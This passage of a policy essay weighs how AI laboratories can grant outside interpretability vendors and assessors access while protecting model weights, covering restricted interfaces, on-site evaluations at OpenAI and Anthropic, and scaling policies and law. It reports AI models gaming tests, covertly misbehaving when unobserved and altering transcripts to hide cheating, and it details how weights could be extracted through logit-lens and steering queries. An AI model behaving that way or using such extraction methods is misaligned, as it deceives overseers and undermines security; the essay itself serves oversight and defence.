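With only the score, the vendor can't steer the model with the probe or compare the probe with others. It also has trouble finding out what the probe detects. If most of the deceptive answers came from role-play, the probe may have learned to recognise role-play. The vendor can check this by asking for a score on honest role-play answers, but only if it has already thought of that explanation.

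| What the server returns | Size | What it reveals | Research it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 20 GB | Every activation at one layer | Work that needs gradients or other layers |
| Probe weights | 20 KB | One direction in the activations, or more if the vendor chooses the examples dishonestly | Looking for unexpected patterns; new kinds of probe |
| Accuracy score | A few bytes | How well the probe works on the chosen test | Steering with the probe; finding out directly what it detects |

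Returning the probe's weights seems a reasonable default while a tool is being developed, because it allows a lot of research and exposes little. A score is enough once the tool works and the lab runs it without the vendor. Raw activations are most useful at the start of a project, when the vendor doesn't yet know what to look for. A lab could provide them for a few hundred answers or let the vendor study them on site.

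### Flexible requests and arbitrary code

If the laboratory adds an operation to the interface for every new technique, vendors can do more, but the interface gradually becomes a way to run any program on a machine that holds the weights.

Anthropic's internal system for studying large models, Garçon, runs arbitrary code, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. This suits a company's own researchers, though each needs a separate copy of the model because sharing one would be unsafe. A vendor with the same freedom could save the weights. Tinker is at the other extreme, since its users can only supply data to fixed functions. NDIF falls in between, as its original design accepts programs built from the 217 basic operations that PyTorch performs on tables of numbers.

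An intervention graph is easier to check than ordinary code because it can't loop back on itself and the server receives all of it before running anything. PyTorch can also work out the size of each result in advance, which nnsight uses to find programming mistakes. A laboratory could use the same feature to reject requests whose results are too large. The more of the Python language an interface accepts, the harder it is to predict these sizes. In a 2025 online discussion of Tinker, an AI safety researcher reported that nnsight's engineers saw little risk of malicious code because the permitted operations were so simple, but conceded that accepting any code from users exposes far more to attack than accepting none.

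Even standard interpretability operations can reveal weights. The logit lens, a common technique, sends activations from a middle layer directly to the model's final layer to see which token the model would predict at that stage. The nnsight documentation shows how to do it in a few lines of code. But if a vendor can also choose the activations, it can use the lens to carry out the composition attack described earlier and recover the final layer's weights column by column. A laboratory could allow the lens only on activations the model produced, and return only the few most likely tokens.

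A vendor can similarly use steering to estimate gradients that the interface withholds. If adding 0.01 to one activation raises an output's score from 2.000 to 2.005, the gradient with respect to that activation is approximately 0.005 / 0.01, or 0.5. Repeating this for each of the 10,000 activations in a layer estimates the layer's full gradient for one token. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out more generally, in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, that users may be able to learn about one part of a model through access to another.

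### Budgets, logs and review

A query budget limits the damage from combinations that the laboratory failed to foresee. At 100 requests a day, the 10,001 requests needed for one gradient would take about three months. The laboratory should also limit the amount of data it sends, since one request could return a gigabyte. At 100 probes a day, each 20 kilobytes, a vendor would receive about 730 megabytes a year, less than a thousandth of a 1-terabyte model. That is probably more probes than the vendor could use. The budget has to cover all of a vendor's accounts together, or an attacker could divide the work among them. It will not protect small secrets, such as the number of layers.

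An intervention graph is a file, so the laboratory can log each request exactly and run it again later. This makes suspicious behaviour easier to recognise than in the Uber case, where an intruder's downloads could pass for the vendor's normal work. If a project concerns deception at one middle layer, a request for the embedding table should set off an alarm. The laboratory can also learn how the vendor's methods work from the logs, so a vendor that wants to keep them secret may prefer an enclave.

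Reviewers can easily inspect a page of text or a chart, but they can't tell whether 10,000 probe weights contain hidden data. Automatic checks suit such results better because they can enforce a maximum size, round the numbers and confirm that enough examples went into each result. Staff can then concentrate on unusual requests and proposals for new operations.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) recommend further safeguards borrowed from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each person's role requires. They consider full white-box access the most dangerous kind, but think that interfaces can reduce the risk because the parameters never leave the developer's servers. This protection works only if nobody can reconstruct the parameters from the returned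 results.

Laboratories also have to keep vendors' requests away from customers' data. Inference servers often process several users' prompts together to save computing power, so a poorly checked vendor request could read activations from a customer's prompt. Running vendors' experiments on separate machines avoids this but costs more.

### How much research one layer would allow

In the 2025 discussion of Tinker, one participant argued that a very simple interface for reading and adding to residual-stream activations, even at just one layer, would be enough for a significant majority of interpretability research on frontier models. Another agreed that most current research should be feasible this way. In their experience, the field had largely stopped swapping the outputs of individual attention heads between prompts and now worked mainly with the residual stream. Modern inference servers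 could also support these operations without a noticeable slowdown.

The person who started the discussion expected that adding access to activations would make an interface like Tinker much more complicated, and might serve only a small part of the research. Another participant said that researchers commonly train sparse autoencoders on more than 500 million activations, which would take up 10 terabytes for a layer 10,000 numbers wide. The laboratory would not want users to keep that much data on their own machines, but users would still need somewhere to analyse it. Even the participant who made the original claim thought that a user who saved enough activations might be able to extract some weights, though with great effort.

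These are the impressions of people who do such research, and nobody in the discussion had counted how many projects would fit. Of the six techniques compared earlier, the one-layer interface would support probes, autoencoders and steering, but would not directly support gradient attribution, weight editing or inspection during training. The claim may well be right for published research, where the three supported techniques are common. It is less convincing for a debugging company, which could use the interface to diagnose many faults but not to repair them in the weights or trace them to the training data.

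A laboratory might also want such an interface for its own staff. One participant guessed that about 90 per cent of the researchers at frontier developers who fine-tune models do so with scripts on machines that can access the weights. Moving some of that work to a restricted interface would reduce the laboratory's insider risk and could spread the cost of building the interface over many more users.

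### Developing tools on open models

A vendor can avoid accessing the closed model by developing its tool on an open one and then giving the tool to the laboratory to run. NDIF's users can already work in a similar way, testing an experiment on a small model on their own computer and then sending the same code to a large one. The vendor can use any technique during development. The laboratory still has to check the code for tampering, but it can run the tool on a disconnected machine and decide which results to share.

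Goodfire's work with Ai2's open model Olmo 3 shows what a vendor can do with access to a model's training data and checkpoints. Goodfire studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. This training improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire's engineers traced part of the problem to pairs in which the response marked as better complied with the request and the other did not. They could then change the training data and compare the results with Ai2's official checkpoints.

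A closed laboratory could run the same method on its own preference data, but it would lose some of the benefit of the vendor's judgement. Goodfire also used its method to find that training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Nobody had thought to test for this. At a closed laboratory, the staff would have to recognise such an oddity themselves or show the vendor some of their training data.

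The finished tool also rarely transfers unchanged. A probe trained on Olmo would be useless on another model, even one of the same width, because each model represents concepts along different directions. The laboratory can reuse the method but has to retrain the probe, and it may have to adapt the code to its own architecture and inference software. If the adapted tool fails, the vendor has to find the fault without seeing the model it failed on. A mock model with the same structure and random weights would help the vendor diagnose crashes, but not a probe that runs properly and gives poor results.

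Finally, the open model may not behave like the closed one. Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One questioned the value of studying how a model performs a task it can barely do. Open models have improved greatly since then, and Goodfire's experiments on Kimi K2 Thinking show that outsiders can study very large ones. But a new closed model may deceive its users in ways that no open model does, and a probe developed on simpler lies could miss that deception. So the laboratory has to test the tool on its own model, using examples of deception that it has confirmed by other means.

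## Bringing outside researchers on site

A laboratory can invite outside researchers into its offices to work on its machines instead of building an interface for them. They can use internal models, training records and tools that would be hard to offer remotely. The weights stay on the laboratory's network, so an intruder who breaks into the visitors' company finds no copy of the model there. The laboratory still has to guard against the visitors themselves and any software they bring.

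On-site work protects weights much better than it protects know-how. A single photograph of a screen might be enough for a dishonest visitor to give away a new training method. Copying a 1-terabyte model this way would take 200 million photographs if each captured 5,000 characters, or 5 kilobytes. At one photograph a second, that would take more than six years.

### From testing finished models to employee-level access

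OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims or add evidence for them. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester who sees only the model can't check those. Apollo adds that models may recognise when someone is testing them. In its view, tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

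While the break-in was still in the news, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these commitments, which covered training, evaluation and deployment. It also warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

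Employee-level access need not include the weight files, since most employees don't need those either. How dangerous it is in other ways depends partly on how many people already have it. Suppose that each person with a certain level of access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a year, willingly or under pressure. Among 500 employees, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent. Six visitors who stay for four months add two person-years of access, which raises the risk by about 0.02 percentage points. Even if interest from spies made each visitor ten times as risky as an employee, the increase would be only about 0.2 points.

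These numbers are invented, but the comparison seems sound for systems that hundreds of employees already use. It doesn't hold for access that only a handful of employees have, where six more people could easily double the risk.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. According to the announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the staff responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. The table lists each assessment's main subject and the access that OpenAI or the assessor has described.

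| Organisation | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed | Answers sampled from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
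| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's platform |

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The team already knows some of OpenAI's methods because Apollo previously tested the company's anti-scheming training and studied how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour.

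METR is examining a single reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. METR chooses what to look for within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitors again.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, has the shortest stay. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December, with a more complete assessment planned for early 2027. At least one of the models Transluce will see is for internal use only.

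### Whether Goodfire can reach the weights

In describing Goodfire's role, OpenAI mentions model internals but not weight files. The general list of what assessors may receive includes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights. But access to a checkpoint can mean just being able to run it, as METR does when it samples answers.

Goodfire's engineers can monitor a training run and trace faults using activations and gradients, without opening a weight file. OpenAI expects its own researchers to make the safety improvements that follow from Goodfire's findings, so Goodfire may not need lasting write access. Goodfire's staff probably see activations and results through the platform while OpenAI keeps the weights.

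The platform's code may have more access than the people using it. If the code runs inside the program that runs the model, as Goodfire's modified inference server did with Kimi K2 Thinking, it can read the weights in memory whatever permissions the engineers have. Until the companies publish more detail, the cautious assumption is that Goodfire's software can reach the weights but its employees can't. OpenAI's main protection would then be to review the code, build it from source and block its outbound connections.

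### What OpenAI's protocol protects, and what it costs the assessor

OpenAI's protocol for these visits has six parts: scope, a secure on-site environment, oversight and disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, and publication. Transluce and Apollo have published terms that show how most of these parts work.

A narrow scope limits what a dishonest visitor, or someone using a visitor's account, can reach. Transluce may ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A narrow scope can also make an assessment useless. Suppose one of five training stages, each equally likely, rewards the model for evading oversight. An assessor who sees only one stage has at most a 20 per cent chance of finding the problem. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know about the gaps.

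The secure environment keeps visitors from taking data with them. OpenAI supplies Transluce's devices, computing power and workspace. Weights are not the only data that needs protection, because Transluce will also read many transcripts and the models' unedited reasoning, which a rival could use to train an imitation. A limit on outbound data designed to slow the theft of weights would hardly delay the theft of this text, since a million words fill only about 6 megabytes.

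The assessor gives up some privacy in return. OpenAI could in principle watch everything done on its devices, including how the visitors test its models. A developer that knows the tests can prepare for them. The enclave trials with Google were meant to avoid this problem by hiding the assessors' prompts. Transluce may bring some of its own tools and tests, which makes it less dependent on OpenAI's but gives OpenAI more outside code to check.

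Working on site also makes the model's security depend on the laboratory's own defences, which are not necessarily strong. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) carried the headline of a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to state hackers. Keeping the weights away from vendors avoids creating less well protected copies, but it does not make the laboratory's own copy more secure.

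The dispute rules mainly protect the assessor. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a group on the OpenAI Foundation's board that is meant to provide independent oversight. If the dispute continues, Transluce can go directly to the committee. The rules also help security somewhat, because a frustrated assessor who can appeal has less reason to leak. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and appeals can take up much of a six-week visit.

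### Conversations with employees

Apollo's team may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI first, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

The rule makes elicitation harder. A researcher talking to a friendly assessor might mention a training method without realizing it. Advance approval lets OpenAI brief the employee and keep a list of who has spoken to whom.

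It also makes candid conversations less likely. An employee who thinks the company has ignored a problem may not want the company to arrange the meeting. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of the four organisations could really talk to employees.

Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. (Attestation here means a statement by the company, not a signed report from a secure enclave.) The condition protects confidential information and keeps rumours out of the report. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, the logs are outside Apollo's scope, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it. It can say that OpenAI declined to attest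 to something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

According to Von Arx, no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She found it odd to call access employee-like without it. The security argument against granting access seems stronger for Slack than for interviews. Years of messages may contain credentials, as Cursor's old records did, as well as research ideas and plans unrelated to the assessment. Someone with a stolen account can search them in minutes. OpenAI could instead give assessors a few relevant channels, after searching them for credentials.

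### Conflicts of interest and publication

Conflict disclosures help the laboratory notice visitors with a stake in a competitor, and help readers notice those with a stake in the laboratory itself. Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

A cooling-off period normally makes people wait before they move to a job that would create a conflict. The wait helps protect a laboratory's secrets because know-how goes out of date. If a secret method halves the cost of training, a competitor improving at the average rate that RAND cites would make up the difference without it in about eight months, so a wait of that length would remove much of the method's value. But few people can do this work, and an assessor may struggle to hire them if each assignment rules out their next job.

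Publication rules give a laboratory time to remove secrets and fix faults. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems assessors find before publication. The delay is easy to justify if an assessor has found, for example, a type of request that the company's monitors miss, since attackers could otherwise use the report to avoid them. But a long delay would let the company release a model before the public heard of its faults.

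OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information. Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. Both organisations can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard, which should make its access easier to compare with that of other assessors.

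Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing any results about internal-only models, which is harder to defend. This restriction keeps competitors from learning about unreleased models, but Apollo's main argument for embedding was that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. If Transluce finds deception only in an internal model, the public report can't include the finding, though the board committee will receive the full version and can act on it. A narrower rule could let Transluce publish the fault but withhold the model's name and abilities.

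### The gap between the pledge and the agreements

Mowshowitz approved of all four choices and was glad that OpenAI had agreed to the work voluntarily, but he concluded that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which he took as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He hoped the pilot would lead to something broader.

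The terms support his conclusion. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI also pointed out that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

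A sharper dispute followed within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were continuing. In a memo, Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

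Chen's word "initial" may matter, because OpenAI promised its list of models and records for the first of two stages. A narrow start therefore doesn't show that the whole assessment will be narrow. But even the first-stage list included several models and checkpoints, monitoring systems, and the behaviour those systems had flagged. If Meinke has described the offer correctly, it is smaller than what OpenAI announced. It would also leave Apollo unable to say much about internal use, the subject of one of its four claims.

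Chen reportedly objected on grounds of fairness and timing, and he did not defend the narrower scope as a security measure. That defence would be hard to make for most of the material, because flagged behaviour and test results are much less dangerous to share than weights, and Apollo's staff would read them on OpenAI's premises.

### Redacted evidence at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how security can limit what an assessor can report, even when the assessor has seen the evidence. Anthropic gave METR internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence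 that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

This is a plausible reason. To show convincingly that research has accelerated, an assessor might list which improvements the company made, when it made them and how much each one helped. A competitor could use the same list as a research plan. More persuasive evidence may therefore be more worth stealing, and controlling where the assessor works and which devices they use doesn't solve this problem once they want to publish.

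Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main point. They have some reason to, because METR reached conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic despite the redactions. In a separate review, METR said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. NPR reported that the assessment raised concern in the field and led to calls for new regulation.

METR could not publish some of the evidence it saw at Anthropic, but it could still use that evidence to reach a conclusion. If Apollo never sees most of OpenAI's training, it cannot reach a conclusion about the part it hasn't seen. For the assessor, a laboratory worried about leaks therefore does less harm by restricting what the report includes than by restricting what visitors may examine. But this leaves the laboratory more exposed to leaks by the visitors themselves, because they leave knowing its secrets.

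### Goodfire's position between two rivals

Goodfire appears to have closer commercial ties to the laboratories than the other three organisations do. Anthropic is an investor, and OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't sold. Mowshowitz suggests judging its motives in that light. Refusing such a large offer is some evidence that Goodfire wants to remain a supplier to the whole field, though its owners may also have expected the company to be worth more later.

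Goodfire's independence makes it more useful to other developers, but it also means that one company may learn several developers' secrets. An engineer might carry know-how from a project at OpenAI to a competitor. This is a more realistic danger than Anthropic learning OpenAI's secrets through its stake in Goodfire alone, because investors don't normally see customers' confidential data.

The vendor's software can also reveal a laboratory's secrets. Suppose OpenAI uses an unusual kind of layer, and Goodfire adds support for it to the platform. If the same release goes to other customers, anyone who reads the code may be able to work out part of OpenAI's architecture. Features that an autoencoder has learned, or a list of common faults that an AI agent consults, could also leak information. A laboratory should therefore have its own branch of the vendor's code and check what goes back into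 the shared version.

Goodfire could assign separate teams to competing laboratories and forbid the teams to discuss the models with each other, in line with RAND's strictest level for protecting know-how. This would be difficult for a small company, because the few engineers who understand an unusual fault may be on the wrong team. Each team would also learn from fewer models, and experience with many different models is part of what makes an outside vendor worth hiring.

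A change of ownership could undo all these precautions. If Goodfire had accepted the offer, OpenAI would have owned a company that Anthropic had backed and gained whatever its staff knew about other customers. A laboratory's contract can require early notice of any sale and give the laboratory the right to end access, recover its data and delete its branch of the code before the sale closes.

### Vetting and contracts

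OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team before the visit and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This lets OpenAI reject someone with an undisclosed link to a competitor or a foreign government, but it also gives OpenAI some choice over its assessors. If a laboratory had to explain each refusal to an independent body, such as OpenAI's board committee, it would be harder to use a security check to exclude a critic.

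How strictly a laboratory vets a visitor should depend on what the visitor will be able to do. Someone who reads selected test results on a supervised laptop needs less vetting than an engineer who can install code on machines that hold weights. If the engineer can also edit the model, a second person should approve each change, however trustworthy the engineer appears. A visitor could be recruited by an outsider after passing the initial vetting, so on long projects the laboratory should repeat it and watch for unusual requests.

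A short visit has an advantage over a standing relationship because the laboratory knows from the start when access should end. It can set Transluce's accounts to expire after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, and require a new decision for any extension. This addresses what Hurel and colleagues call access persistence. A debugging vendor that stays throughout training has no natural end date, so its contract should set one.

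Contracts can also cover what technical controls can't, such as how long visitors must keep a method secret, whom they may work for next and how quickly their employer must report a breach. Fireworks' slow warning to Notion shows why the reporting deadline matters. A contract requiring notice within 24 hours would not have prevented the theft, but it would have let customers cancel their credentials sooner.

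The threat of damages is less useful against the theft of a model. A frontier model costs far more to train than a small non-profit could repay, and a court can't make a foreign intelligence service return a copy. If one of the visitors was bribed, their employer may also have done nothing wrong. A laboratory should therefore protect weights with technical limits that hold even if a visitor breaks the agreement. Contracts are more useful for protecting know-how, because the most likely source of a leak is an honest engineer who later joins a competitor and needs to know what to keep confidential.

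## How laboratories decide who gets access

None of these protections completely removes the risk from outsiders, so a laboratory also has to judge what it would gain by letting them look inside its models. Its own staff might get the same results, but other people might not believe those results.

### What deep access has revealed

An assessor with black-box access can show that a model misbehaves, but often not why. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) introduces a joint paper, led by Stephen Casper, that argues for giving assessors more than black-box access. Apollo thinks looking inside a model justifies greater confidence in claims about its safety. Charnock and colleagues say shallow tests can lead assessors to miss a dangerous ability, or to overestimate one because they had no time to rerun a test. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute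 had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Models have also begun to recognise tests, and some behave better when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. If the runs with those passages removed are the better guide to real use, an ordinary test would have missed almost half of the covert misbehaviour.

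Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers looked for unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, using probes and a tool that puts activations into words. The rate was 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness the model wrote down.

Apollo concludes that assessors need the model's raw reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and access to versions with weaker safeguards. If a developer steers its model to make it less aware that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside assessors to have the same control. None of this requires a copy of the weights, and a laboratory could provide most of it through a restricted interface. The evidence came from a developer's own staff or from a project that Apollo ran jointly with a developer, so it shows that looking inside models is useful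 but not that outsiders do it better.

Goodfire's work on reward hacking is more direct evidence of what a vendor can contribute. In September 2026, its engineers tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents. Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its definition was broad and included copying a memorised solution or reasoning about hidden tests, so the figures don't mean that the models sabotaged most of their tasks.

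Goodfire's engineers found the internal signal for cheating by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. Probes for this signal worked on tasks well beyond those examples and caught cases that a second language model missed when it read the written reasoning. The probes also cost much less to run than the second model. But Goodfire sells monitoring tools, and it did not test the probes on a closed model. A laboratory could also build similar probes itself from the published method.

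Apollo Research's argument about the Hugging Face break-in supports earlier access more than deeper access. The OpenAI models involved were trying to find out how to cheat on a test, and they tried to alter their own transcripts to hide it, according to Goodfire. Apollo has a good case that testing the finished model would come too late to catch this. But OpenAI's own staff had access throughout development and did not prevent the break-in, so outsiders with earlier access might not have prevented it either.

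### What Anthropic's security policy promises

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic has since revised its policy several times, and some revisions affect how much protection it promises for models that vendors can access.

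Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, required strong protection against most thieves for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and the broad, untargeted hacking that some states carry out. It excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state had compromised. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). The company widened the exclusion in the same month it first activated ASL-3.

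Vendors did not fit neatly into these categories. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to document how a model would meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. This rule would have covered a vendor that held the weights. The policy was less clear about a vendor's engineer who worked on Anthropic's own systems. Readers publicly disputed whether the policy covered thefts by a data-centre company's staff, and the same question applies to such an engineer.

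In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, separating what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, RAND's SL4, the security level meant to stop a state's routine operations, became one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not introduce the required safeguards in time, but it did not lower any existing safeguard.

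Anthropic's reason was that a company acting alone might fall behind its competitors, which it thought would be bad for safety. It also cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. This explanation is reasonable, but a laboratory that can't promise to keep state hackers out of its own systems has even more reason not to create a second copy of the weights at a smaller company.

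In 2024, Anthropic published more detailed, non-binding security plans that are closer to what a tooling vendor would encounter. They include research tools that work without direct access to the weights, temporary permissions that require a colleague's approval, and scans of incoming software packages. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders. It would loosen safeguards for partners who needed it only after checking that they were trustworthy and their work was beneficial.

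Such policies can still miss some outsiders. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported an 11-month gap in safeguards, which Anthropic had disclosed in its own risk report. The contractors were using the models and had no reported access to the weights. But Anthropic had designed safeguards specifically for bioweapon risks and had not applied them to a large group of outsiders.

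The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Under the policy's February rewrite, these reviewers receive the company's risk reports with few or no redactions and publicly review its reasoning. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust's role makes the reviewers more independent, but reviewing a report is no substitute for examining the model.

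### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and protect them against cyberattacks. Under a more detailed Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code does not specify what each of these involves.

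Charnock and colleagues propose an interpretation that uses the same three labels as Hurel and colleagues, AL1 to AL3. Black-box access and basic information (AL1) might be enough for a minor update. Partial access to the internals and substantial information (AL2) might be needed for a significant jump in ability. White-box access and comprehensive information (AL3) would suit a much larger jump, or a release that depends on the test results. Regulators have not adopted this scheme, but it would at least help a developer and an evaluator say what they disagree about.

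The Code is more specific about access for a developer's own evaluators. Apollo Research points out that adequate access for them includes activations, gradients and output scores where appropriate. Apollo wants regulators to clarify what counts as state-of-the-art access for outsiders.

The word "appropriate" does not specify how to weigh access against security. A company could give outsiders less access and cite its duty to protect the model, and a regulator would have to decide case by case whether this was justified. The duties to provide access and to protect the model conflict much less if evaluators work through a restricted interface, because this creates no new copy of the weights for the company to protect.

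California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess those risks, and how it protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Vendors fall under the second requirement, but the law doesn't specify a security level for them. It also doesn't give outside evaluators a right of access.

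### Five ways to get the work done

A laboratory can do interpretability work itself, acquire a vendor, license a vendor's tools and run them internally, host outsiders, or refuse outside help without replacing it. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the risks described earlier.

| Option | Security | Independence | Quality of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in-house | No new outsiders | None | Staff know the model well but may share the same blind spots |
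| Buy the vendor | New staff and code, but under the laboratory's control | None | Gains specialists, who then see fewer other companies' models |
| License the tools | No outside staff, but outside code | Little | Depends on how well the laboratory's staff use the tools |
| Host outsiders | Weights stay in place, but visitors learn secrets | High, if they choose what to examine and can publish | Fresh methods, but less time and context |
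| Refuse | No added risk | None | No new findings |

The strongest alternative to hiring a vendor is doing the work in-house. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could realistically learn. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, takes different skills from building models and does little to help sell them. Outside specialists can develop those skills and use them at several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks outside assessments can complement but not replace internal work.

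When a laboratory buys a vendor, as OpenAI considered doing with Goodfire, the vendor's engineers come under the laboratory's own vetting and monitoring. The purchase doesn't immediately make their software safer, because the code still has the same dependencies. It could also reduce what the engineers learn from other models, because competitors would be unlikely to let a rival's employees inspect theirs.

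Licensing suits a tool that already works, such as a probe the laboratory runs every day. It is less suitable for diagnosing an unexplained fault, because the people who know the tool best can't see the model.

The choice depends mainly on who has to believe the result. A laboratory that wants to repair a fault can check whether the repair works, so the engineer's independence matters little. But if it wants to convince a government or the public that its model is safe, an employee's word is much less convincing. A laboratory could therefore license tools for routine debugging and host outsiders to check its most important claims. This would also limit deep access to the few people who need it.

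### Whether each extra party is worth the exposure

The incidents at Fireworks and Irregular support the objection that hosting or hiring an outside company adds a way to fail, and that the laboratory can't fully control that company. On this view, a laboratory that already employs interpretability researchers has little reason to take the risk.

A rough calculation shows when the objection is right. Let p be the extra chance of theft in a year, and T the harm a theft would do. Let q be the chance that outsiders find a serious fault that the staff would have missed, and F the harm they would prevent by finding it. Access is worthwhile, ignoring its other costs and benefits, if

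qF > pT.

Suppose q is 2 per cent. If the outsiders work on site and add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of theft, access is worthwhile if a theft would do less than ten times the harm of the fault. If the laboratory instead sends the weights to a vendor with a 5 per cent yearly risk of a breach, access is worthwhile only if a theft would do less than 40 per cent of the harm of the fault. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate that the objection is much stronger against some arrangements than others.

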